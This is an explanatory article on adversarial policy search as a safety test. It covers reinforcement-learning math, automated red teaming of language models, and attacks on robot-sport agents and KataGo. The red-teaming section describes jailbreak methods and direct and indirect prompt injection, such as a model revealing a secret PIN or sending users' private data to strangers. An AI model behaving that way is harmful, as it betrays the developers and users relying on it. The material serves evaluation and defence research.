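# Adversarial policy search as a safety evaluation: from game-playing agents to language models

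## Reinforcement learning, language models and red teaming: the basic ideas

Adversarial policy search tests an AI system by training a second one to make it fail. The system under test is called the victim, and its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) stay fixed throughout. The second system, the attacker, interacts with the victim repeatedly, receives a reward each time the victim fails, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. Researchers first tried this on simulated robots and on programs that play Go. AI developers now use it on language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, to find unsafe behaviour before release.

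A successful attack shows, at the least, that the victim can fail in that way. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of adversarial testing an "existence proof". It finds examples of bad behaviour, including some of a kind nobody had thought to look for, but does not measure how often they occur. A developer deciding whether to release a model usually wants to know how often it will fail among real users and whether it is safer than the last one. An attacker trained only to find weak spots is poorly suited to measuring either. A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, take such a result as evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases", which leaves open how the model would respond to anything the attacker never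 tried.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a state and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. The agent picks actions according to its policy, which gives each available action $a$ in each state $s$ a probability, written $\pi(a \mid s)$.

For example, an agent might start on the middle square of a five-square corridor. The right end has a prize worth 1, the left end has a pit worth 0, and the game ends when the agent reaches either. The state is the square the agent is on, and the actions are stepping left and stepping right. An untrained policy might choose each action with probability one half on every square, while a good policy would nearly always step right.

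Discounting settles how much a late reward counts. The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, walking straight to the prize takes two steps and returns 0.9. Stepping back once on the way (right, left, right, right) takes four steps and returns about 0.73. With $\gamma = 1$, both routes have the same return.

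Policy-gradient methods let the agent play, score what followed each action, and adjust the weights so that actions with good outcomes become more probable. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual estimate of the adjustment as

$$\hat{g} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \hat{A}_t\right]$$

Here $\theta$ are the policy's weights, and the gradient term is the direction in which to move them to make action $a_t$ more probable in state $s_t$. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ estimates how much higher the return is after that action than the policy's average return from that state. In the corridor, a policy that steps left or right at random has an expected return of about 0.38 from the middle square. A straight walk to the prize returned 0.9, so its first step gets an advantage of roughly +0.52, and "right" becomes more probable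 there. The first step of a walk into the pit gets an advantage of −0.38 and becomes less probable.

Two features of this formula matter for attacks. First, it needs only the reward's numerical value, not the details of how the environment produced it, so the victim can remain a black box and any program can supply the reward. Perez and colleagues rely on this freedom. Second, the agent learns only from actions it has taken, so nothing makes a winning move more probable if it never comes up in the sampled games.

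A few lucky games can push the weights too far. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced, limits each update. It compares the new policy with the one that played the games, through the ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) / \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$, and maximises the average of

$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\right)$$

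The clip function limits the ratio to a narrow band. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if an action had a probability of 10% and turned out well, raising its probability above 12% brings no further gain in this update. Later rounds of play can raise it further if warranted.

In practice PPO also needs a learned value function, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, to estimate how well the policy normally does from a given state. For a large language model that can mean training a second large network. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without one by comparing several attempts at the same task. The agent makes a group of attempts, and each attempt's advantage is its reward $R_i$ minus the group's average $\bar{R}$, usually divided by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_R$:

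$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

If a success gets a reward of 1 and a failure gets 0, and two attacks out of eight succeed, the average reward is 0.25. The two successes then get an advantage of about +1.7 and the six failures about −0.6. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that task. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) applies GRPO to red teaming language models.

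### A language model as a policy

A language model is a policy because it chooses one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) defines the state as the input together with the text so far, the action as the next token, and the set of actions as the whole vocabulary. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the same mapping and treats the environment as deterministic, because choosing a token adds it to the text. Since a text ends after finitely many tokens, the discount factor can be 1.

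Reinforcement learning with a language model differs from the corridor example mostly in scale and timing. The model has tens of thousands of possible actions or more at each step, and in red teaming the reward typically comes only at the end. A red-team language model (a model that writes inputs meant to make another model misbehave) produces its attack token by token, the victim answers, and the score for that answer is the reward for the whole attack. Newer attackers do more within one episode. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker at OpenAI that uses a terminal and a tool for querying the victim, so it can test and edit many drafts before submitting one.

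Nobody starts such an attacker from random weights. It begins as an ordinary language model that writes fluent and varied text, and training on reward alone can destroy both qualities. Hence the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the penalty charges the new policy $\pi$ for its distance from the initial policy $\pi_0$:

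$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[R(x)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right]$$

The best possible policy under this objective gives each text $x$ a probability proportional to $\pi_0(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}$. Suppose 1 in 100 of the initial model's questions makes the victim fail, and the reward is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The successful questions then rise from 1% of the output to about 2.7% with $\beta = 1$, and to about 36% with $\beta = 0.25$. In both cases they keep their initial proportions relative to one another, so a strange question stays rarer than a natural one. Without the penalty, a policy that repeats one successful question forever scores as well as any other.

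Perez and colleagues add a KL penalty to keep their attacker from collapsing onto a single rewarding text. They weight the penalty by $\alpha$ and the reinforcement-learning loss by $1 - \alpha$, and treat a lower $\alpha$ as giving more reward but less variety.

### Red teaming and its vocabulary

Red teaming is named after military and security exercises in which one group plays the enemy. In AI, it means probing a system for behaviour that its developer does not want. People first did this by hand, and still do. According to *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the company has brought in outside testers for its frontier releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. In automated red teaming, a program writes the attacks.

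Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with biological weapons. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets the model to comply anyway. Wallace and colleagues list rewording, fictional role-play and indirection among the common methods.

Prompt injection is a different failure, in which text from a less trusted source gets the model to act against instructions from a more trusted one. The model's developers rank these sources, with system instructions at the top, followed by instructions from the developer who built the product, then the user's, then text returned by tools such as a web search. In a direct injection, the attack is in the user's own message. For example, the user might get the model to reveal a PIN that the developer told it to keep secret. The failure is that the model obeyed the user over the developer. It is not a jailbreak, because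 the PIN itself is harmless. In an indirect injection, the attack is in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for a user, and the user is the one harmed, for instance when the model sends private data to a stranger.

Any such test needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may see, change and query, and what counts as success. For indirect injections, Wallace and colleagues let their attacker alter a single tool response, or a set of files without special privileges, and query the victim a limited number of times. If an attacker succeeded by rewriting the user's privileged configuration file, the result would not be evidence about injections, because a stranger who controls only a web page can't edit that file.

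A judge then decides whether the victim failed. Chouldechova and colleagues write the judge as a function $J(R; P)$ that takes the victim's response $R$ and the harmful request $P$ and returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The judge can be a person, a program that searches for certain strings, or another language model. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) uses a language model to judge success against whatever goal the tester has set, and its verdict becomes the attacker's reward. Any of these judges is a proxy for whether the response really breaks the developer's policy, and it can miss a violation or flag a response that complies.

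The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases that the judge counts as failures. The trouble lies in the word "cases". One convention counts attempts: out of all the attacks sent, how many worked? Another counts scenarios or requests: for how many of them did at least one of $k$ attempts work? These are different numbers and can lie very far apart. If a single attempt at a scenario succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success is

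$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

This comes to 0.98 for $p = 0.01$ and $k = 392$, the number of responses per request in one jailbreaking study that Chouldechova and colleagues examine. A model that resists 99 attempts in 100 then has an ASR of 1% by the first convention and 98% by the second.

The average ASR per attempt is also not enough to calculate the ASR over several attempts. Suppose two victims each have an ASR of 10% per attempt, but the first fails one time in ten on every scenario, while the second always fails on a tenth of the scenarios and never on the rest. If the attacker gets twenty attempts at each scenario, the first victim's ASR rises to about 88% and the second's stays at 10%. If the attacker studies each refusal before trying again, the attempts are no longer independent, and the formula that gives 88% no longer applies.

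Both conventions are in current use, sometimes within one paper. Wallace and colleagues define ASR in one experiment as the percentage of test cases in which at least one attack succeeds, and in another they report the average over attempts. *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's blog post on the same system, also uses the average over attempts in its chart of progress across model releases. An ASR is close to meaningless unless it is reported with its $k$, the judge and the threat model.

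### From simulated robots to production models

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues used PPO to train attackers against fixed opponents in simulated robot sports, and gave the method its name. In 2022 researchers applied the method to Go, training attackers against KataGo, a program that normally plays above human level. In the same year Perez and colleagues were the first to train a red-team language model by reinforcement learning. They used advantage actor-critic (A2C), an older policy-gradient method than PPO.

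By 2024, much of the effort had gone into making attacks more varied. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) first generated a wide range of attack goals, then trained an attacker to pursue them. Hong and colleagues, in work that *TriPlay-RL* (2026) places in the same history, rewarded the attacker for test cases unlike its earlier ones.

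In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to train the victim as well, through self-play, in which attacker and defender (the victim) train against each other at the same time. *TriPlay-RL* adds a third learner, an evaluator that scores the defender's answers. In July 2026 OpenAI published GPT-Red, an attacker trained against a population of defenders, with roughly as much computing power as the company uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a production model.

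## How a fixed victim becomes a problem for one learner

Unlike the agent in the corridor, an attacker shares its environment with a victim that also acts, so what happens next depends on both of them. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Littman (1994) proposed modeling such situations as Markov games. In each state $s$ the attacker picks an action $a$ and the victim picks an action $b$. The environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a, b)$ and gives the attacker a reward $R(s, a, b)$. If the game is zero-sum, the victim's reward is the negative of the attacker's.

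Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes an environment whose rules stay the same. This assumption fails when two players learn at the same time, because an action that worked earlier may fail once the opponent has changed. Freezing the victim makes the assumption hold again.

### From two players to one

With its weights fixed, the victim draws its action in state $s$ from fixed probabilities $\pi_v(b \mid s)$. For the attacker, it makes no difference whether that draw comes from a second player or from a random mechanism in the environment. So the victim can go into the environment's rules, by averaging over everything it might do:

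$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi_v(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

$$R_\alpha(s, a) = \sum_b \pi_v(b \mid s)\, R(s, a, b)$$

The left-hand sides contain only states and the attacker's own actions, so they define a Markov decision process (MDP), the single-agent problem that PPO and similar methods are built to solve. Gleave and colleagues define their attack this way, and *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) does the same for attacks on traffic navigation. For this to hold, $s$ must include everything the victim bases its choice on. Some of the simulated robots kept a memory between steps that an attacker cannot see, which makes the attacker's problem harder than a standard MDP.

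Nobody computes these sums in practice. The attacker acts, the frozen victim responds, and the simulator returns the next state and the reward, which gives one sample from $T_\alpha$ and $R_\alpha$. Gleave and colleagues allow their attacker unlimited samples but no access to the victim's weights or internal activations. Even an attacker that knows the rules of the game doesn't know $T_\alpha$, which depends on the victim's policy, so it has to learn by trial and error. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) makes the same reduction to one player, but its threat model gives the attacker more access, letting it look up the victim's move probabilities while it plans ahead.

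A frozen victim is also realistic. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a system and then freeze it, so that further training can't introduce new faults. The tester can therefore attack exactly what the developer will ship. But if the developer later retrains the system, $T_\alpha$ changes, and an attack that worked before may no longer work.

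### What a win proves

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the victim plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The game has a single state, so the attacker's whole problem fits in a small table:

| Attacker plays | Against rock (50%) | Against paper (25%) | Against scissors (25%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
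| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.25 |

The best response is to play paper every time, which earns +0.25 a round on average. Littman notes that every MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, while a Markov game may have none. An attacker can therefore be predictable and still do as well as possible against a frozen victim. An opponent free to adapt would beat it by playing scissors, which is one reason a successful adversarial policy need not be a good player.

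Exploitability measures how much the best response gains. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines it as what a best-responding adversary wins beyond its value of the game:

$$\text{expl}(\pi_v) = \max_{\pi} u(\pi, \pi_v) - v^*$$

Here $u(\pi, \pi_v)$ is the attacker's average return with policy $\pi$, and $v^*$ is its average return if both sides play optimally. In rock-paper-scissors, $v^*$ is zero. The victim in the table has an exploitability of 0.25, compared with zero for a victim that plays each move a third of the time.

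The maximum runs over every possible attacker, and training produces just one of them, $\hat\pi$. Since a maximum is at least as large as any of the values it ranges over,

$$u(\hat\pi, \pi_v) - v^* \;\le\; \text{expl}(\pi_v)$$

A trained attacker gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, because exploitability is the highest average any attacker can earn. If training ends with an attacker that plays paper 80% of the time and rock 20%, it earns 0.2 a round, so the victim's exploitability is at least 0.2. The bound holds however the attacker learned and however strange its play looks. But it depends on the attacker's true average, which the tester can only estimate. Over 100 rounds, always playing paper typically gives an average within about 0.08 of the true 0.25. A tester who trains several attackers and keeps the best should measure it again on fresh games, or luck will inflate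 the result.

Forgetting to subtract $v^*$ is a worse mistake, because a loss is evidence of a weakness only if a better policy could have avoided it. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, computed the value of five games, including a 3×3 version of Dark Hex, a board game in which the players can't see each other's moves. The first player always wins under optimal play, so if an attacker moves first and wins every game, we learn nothing about its victim. Rudolph and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging over both seats. Gleave and colleagues keep to zero-sum games because of a related difficulty in cooperative settings such as driving, where even the optimal policy may be exploitable.

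Nobody knows $v^*$ for the simulated robots, so Gleave and colleagues compare the adversarial policy with the regular opponent the victim had trained against. If the victim and that opponent had been in a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its policy alone, no replacement for the opponent could have done better. The adversarial policy did do better, so they weren't in equilibrium. This shows only that at least one of the two was playing badly, and it could have been the regular opponent. The claim that the victim played badly therefore also relies on evidence from the robot experiments that it could have won.

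In some games, exploitability can fail to distinguish strong players from weak ones. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess player who loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a player who always resigns, because a perfect opponent beats both. They suggest also considering how much training the attacker needs. Neither number measures the failure rate in ordinary use.

### What a failed search leaves open

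Suppose the attacker in the rock-paper-scissors example learns only to play rock. It earns 0, the value of the game, so the tester finds no weakness even though the victim's exploitability is 0.25.

Such a miss can happen easily because a policy-gradient method learns only from actions it has taken. If the initial policy plays paper once in 10,000 rounds and training lasts 1,000 rounds, there is about a 90% chance that paper never comes up. In *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks*, Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues (2018) use the term "resource-bounded best response" for the best strategy that a player can actually compute. Because the player may not be able to compute every strategy, this response may be worse than the true best response, and the result alone does not show whether it is.

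Timbers and colleagues measured how much of a player's exploitability their trained attacker missed, using poker players simple enough that the exact figure can be calculated. They compared the attacker with an older search that relies on hand-written poker knowledge. Against a player who always calls, the trained attacker found 69% of the known weakness. The older search found 99.1%, because its hand-written rule assumes an opponent who always calls. The trained attacker did better against a player who moves at random, finding 98.9% of the weakness compared with 64.6% for the older search.

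Their attack failed more plainly in chess. The attacker learned to beat an early checkpoint of an AlphaZero-style program (one that learns by playing itself) but found no way to beat later ones. Those later versions were still beatable, since even the finished program couldn't beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues attribute the failure to a missing learning signal, because an attacker that never wins has no successful play to reinforce.

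Research on image classifiers had the same problem on a larger scale. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) re-examined defences against tiny changes to an image's pixels. A stronger search cut one defended model's accuracy from 75% to 0% and another's from 75% to below 10%. They define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between its true risk under attack and the risk measured with that particular attack. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote that other researchers had quickly shown most published defences to be incorrect.

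Weaknesses that are hard to find also make it difficult to compare versions. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes attackers trained against frozen checkpoints of Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The attackers won less from the later checkpoints. The paper treats their winnings as a lower bound on Solly's exploitability, so the drop could mean either that Solly became less exploitable or that its remaining weaknesses became harder to find.

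Uesato and colleagues suggest that it is more useful for the tester to ask whether the search would detect a weakness if the model had one. One way to answer this is to run the search first on victims with known weaknesses, as Timbers and colleagues did. If the search regularly finds those weaknesses but finds none in a new victim, the result is some evidence in the new victim's favour, at least regarding similar weaknesses, but it is not proof.

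### Input noise and ordinary tests

Most earlier attacks on reinforcement-learning agents added small perturbations to what the victim observes, such as noise in a camera image. The mathematics can be identical to that of an adversarial policy, as in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which also treats a fixed victim as part of the environment and solves the resulting single-agent problem. But an adversarial policy can affect what the victim observes only by acting in the environment they share. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a road, where other drivers and pedestrians can affect what a car's camera records but can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. An adversarial policy isn't limited to small changes, though, and can steer the game into any situation that the rules allow. A victim that is robust to one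 type of attack may therefore not be robust to the other.

An ordinary test suite estimates something else altogether. It averages the victim's loss $\ell$ over inputs from some fixed distribution $D$, while the attacker looks for the worst case:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\ell(x)] \qquad \text{against} \qquad \sup_{x}\, \ell(x)$$

If a tester plays the 50/25/25 victim equally often against always-rock, always-paper and always-scissors, the victim's expected score is zero, the same as a perfect player's. More games would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the worst case of −0.25.

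Testing against a very strong opponent doesn't solve this, because optimal play protects the player who uses it but may not exploit the other side's mistakes. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player, who plays each move a third of the time, also breaks even with this victim. Timbers and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in Leduc, a small poker game, where a nearly perfect player took only 30% of what it could have won from a weak opponent.

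Littman showed in 1994 how misleading such tests can be, using a simple soccer game on a 4×5 grid. The policy that scored best came from training two copies of Q-learning, an older reinforcement-learning method, against each other. It won 99.5% of its games against a random opponent and 76.3% against a hand-built one. But when Littman froze the policy and trained a challenger to beat it, the policy lost every completed game. A policy trained for the worst case won only 53.7% of its games against the hand-built opponent, but it still won 37.5% against its own challenger. Q-learning produces deterministic policies, and in this game every deterministic attack on the goal has a perfect defence.

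### Why self-play leaves weaknesses behind

Littman's losing player and the robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked had all learned through self-play. There are two reasons why self-play may not remove such weaknesses, even though each player spends its whole training facing an opponent that is rewarded for exploiting them.

Self-play works best in transitive games, where if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) explain in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play is based on the assumption that a new version that beats the last one will also beat all the earlier ones. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, where a learner that starts with rock moves to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the one before it but loses every round to an opponent that always plays the counter to it.

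Imperfect information often produces such cycles, but they also occur in games where both players see the whole board. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a cycle among successive self-play versions of an AlphaZero program for Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose a general model of games as a spinning top, whose height represents overall skill and whose width represents the number of cycles among players of similar skill. A highly skilled agent can still have opponents of equal or lower overall skill that beat it.

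Training against a mixture of all earlier versions helps. In fictitious play, each new version is a best response to the average of its predecessors, and in two-player zero-sum games the exploitability of that average shrinks towards zero. But this guarantee depends on finding a true best response at every iteration, which, as Rudolph and colleagues point out, means solving an entire reinforcement-learning problem each time.

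The other reason is that training moves in small steps. Two players can reach a local equilibrium, in which neither gains from a slight change, although one of them would gain a lot from a completely different strategy. Oliehoek and colleagues show that such a point can be arbitrarily far from a true equilibrium, and that extra computing power alone may not get the players out. A rock-paper-scissors player who adjusts its probabilities directly can't get stuck like this, because it can always shift a little probability towards a better move. A neural network changes its weights instead, and there may be no small change that makes the better strategy slightly more likely. Gleave and colleagues expect their method to work even on victims in a local equilibrium, because the attacker is trained from scratch, starting from a random point that probably lies outside it.

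Self-play can still work well. Across 7,000 training runs, Rudolph and colleagues found that well-tuned PPO and similar methods, with a bonus for keeping play random, matched or beat algorithms designed to approach an equilibrium. They caution that they tested only five games, four of them similar. They could establish the result because these games are small enough to compute exploitability exactly, in about 30 to 90 seconds. No-limit Texas Hold'em has around $10^{160}$ decision points and Go has even more, so testers of those games have to rely on the lower bound on exploitability that a trained attacker provides.

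## Adversarial policies in simulated sport and in Go

Experiments by Gleave and colleagues on simulated robots, and later experiments on Go, provide evidence that the victims could have avoided their losses by playing better. They also show the results of attempts to repair the victims.

### Four robot games

Gleave and colleagues attacked victim policies that Bansal and colleagues had released in 2018 with *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*. The victims had trained through self-play against older versions of their opponents for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps. The games run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each robot observes the positions and velocities of its own joints, the contact forces on them, and the positions of its opponent's joints.

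In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids compete in a round arena, and the last one standing wins. Sumo Ants is the same game with four-legged bodies.

The attackers trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victims. Their training took about eight hours on four processor cores. They received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Gleave and colleagues trained five attackers per victim from different random starting points and evaluated the best one over 1,000 games.

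In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker played the blocker and won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the regular opponent. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. In Kick and Defend, the attacker played in goal and also never stood up, yet it beat the typical victim more often than the regular opponents did.

The sumo results were weaker. A humanoid loses at sumo as soon as it lies down, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the arena. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The attacker won 62% and 45% of games against the other two, less than the best regular opponents did. The attackers did poorly in Sumo Ants.

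Gleave and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar behaviour alone could defeat the victims, using two opponents that nobody had optimised, one that moved at random and one that didn't move at all. Both won less than 1% of games in sumo and You Shall Not Pass, so unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't defeat these victims. In Kick and Defend they won as many as 30% to 50%, presumably because the kicker often fails to score even when nobody is defending. An attacker's win rate in that game is therefore less impressive than the same rate in the others.

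### Why the runner fell

Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner to the attacker by replacing the opponent's joint positions in its input with constant values typical of the start of a game. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the same attacker, which is the best evidence that the original runner could have won. Since only the input had changed, the attacker must have been winning through what the runner saw rather than by physically blocking it.

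Against the regular blocker, the blinded runner did worse than the sighted one, losing 78% of games rather than 47%. Which runner is better therefore depends on the opponent, even in a game that seems to depend only on skill. An ideal reasoner would never do worse with more information, because it could ignore whatever didn't help.

Gleave and colleagues suspected that a victim becomes easier to attack as the attacker controls more of its input. An opponent's joint positions contribute 24 numbers to the victim's input when the opponent is a humanoid and 15 when it is an ant, and the attackers did much better in Sumo Humans than in Sumo Ants. Earlier work on image classifiers had found a similar pattern. But this comparison covers only two bodies, which also differ in other ways. A four-legged robot is probably harder to topple than a two-legged one, regardless of its input.

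They also recorded the activations in the victims' networks (the outputs of 128 internal units) at each time step. They fitted a statistical model, a mixture of 20 Gaussian distributions, to activations from games against a regular opponent, and used it to calculate how likely the activations from other games were. Activations from games against the attacker were the least likely, but those from games against the random opponent were nearly as unlikely, and that opponent hardly ever won at sumo or You Shall Not Pass. Unusual activations may be part of how the attack works, but they can't fully explain it.

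### Retraining the victim

The natural fix is to train the victim against the attacker. Gleave and colleagues continued training the runner in You Shall Not Pass this way, and the attacker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. (The paper gives the original rate as both 86% and 87%.) But the runner lost its skill against the regular blocker. A second runner, retrained against both opponents, lost less of that skill, though the regular blocker's win rate against it still rose from 48% to 57%.

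They then froze the retrained runners and trained new attackers against them. The new attackers won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner, but they won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner up. Gleave and colleagues see some progress in this, because the attacker could no longer rely on confusing the runner and had to interfere with it physically. Judged by win rates alone, the retraining would seem to have achieved nothing.

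### Other objectives for the attacker

In later work on the same kind of game, *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-Player Competitive Games* (Guo et al., 2021) dropped the zero-sum assumption and redesigned the attacker's reward. Gong et al. and Zheng et al. used curiosity and other forms of intrinsic motivation, rewarding the attacker for exploring unfamiliar situations as well as for winning. The exploration bonus gives the attacker a learning signal while it is still losing every game.

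Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, added a network that learns to imitate the victim. A second network learns to distinguish the imitator's play from the victim's, and the imitator learns to produce play that the second network misclassifies as the victim's. The imitator's objective also subtracts the attacker's expected return, which pushes it to become a tougher opponent than the victim. The attacker uses the imitator to predict the victim's actions in situations their games haven't reached yet. Bui and colleagues report more wins and draws than earlier methods in the same four robot games. Victims retrained against these attackers also became more resistant to attackers from other methods.

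### From clumsy robots to KataGo

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the robots played below human level, so their weaknesses might have come from limited ability. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

In Go, two players take turns placing a stone on a 19×19 grid or passing. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the game ends when both players pass in a row. The Go program KataGo uses a neural network to propose moves and estimate the chance of winning. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that without search KataGo plays like a weak professional, and that with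 about 128 or more visits per move it plays above human level.

The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Like KataGo, it used search, usually with 600 visits. During search, it chose its own moves in the normal way and sampled the victim's replies from KataGo's network. This takes little compute but is inexact, because it leaves out KataGo's own search. An exact version would run that search for every simulated reply, multiplying the compute by the victim's number of visits.

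A network with random weights loses almost every game to KataGo, and the chess attacker of Timbers and colleagues had failed for lack of wins. Wang and colleagues therefore started their attacker against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved it to stronger versions as its win rate passed a threshold. For the main attack, they then raised the final version's search in steps to 131,072 visits. KataGo's training method also makes a network predict details such as which player will own each point on the board, so the attacker could learn something about the game even from its losses.

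The first successful attack exploited the scoring rules. The attacker secured one corner and left a few stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. When KataGo passed, the attacker also passed, which ended the game. Under the computer rules used, KataGo got no points for territory that still contained enemy stones, so it lost. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

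Human players would have agreed that the stray stones were dead and removed them. Wang and colleagues still count the losses as real failures, because KataGo had trained on the rules used and its options for human-style play were switched off. KataGo also badly overestimated its chances. In a sample of 250 games, it put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move in every game, but it won only three.

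The researchers then blocked the attack with a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. But the rule also stopped KataGo from passing in positions where passing is the right move because whoever plays next loses stones. A later attacker learned to set up such positions.

### The cyclic attack

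A new attacker, trained from scratch against the patched KataGo, found a quite different strategy. It places a small group of stones, gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around it, then surrounds and captures the ring, which decides the game. KataGo could prevent this by capturing the small group first, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

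This attacker won all 1,048 of its games against the patched KataGo playing without search, and 95.7% when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move. Against the original program, it won 97.3% at 4,096 visits, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million, though the last two figures come from only 50 games each. At ten million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the attacker took 14% as much compute as training KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues later estimated 10%.

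More search does help the victim. A Go expert on the team picked ten positions in which KataGo, searching with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. Those positions came from games against an earlier version of the attacker, though. The final version had trained against deeper search, and its traps took more moves to play out. In five positions from games KataGo lost to it while searching with a million visits, KataGo didn't find the right move even with a billion.

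The attacker is a poor Go player. A novice on the team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on the public server KGS it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It therefore can't have beaten KataGo by being a stronger player overall. Tseng and colleagues note that an amateur could defend against the attack almost every time.

Wang and colleagues also tested the attacker, without retraining it, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies.

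People were far better at transferring the attack to other Go programs. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, learned it from the game records and played it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, a version of KataGo, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero even when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the attack against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

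The game records may be more useful to a tester than the attacker that produced them, because the trained network specialises in one victim, while a person who understands the weakness can look for it elsewhere. By the end of its training, the passing attacker won only about 22% of games against an older version of KataGo because it had adapted to the newest one. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals used it, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before.

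### What the defences achieved

In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, changed its training so that 0.08% of its self-play games began with the cyclic attack already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker against the retrained networks, adding about half the original amount of training, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

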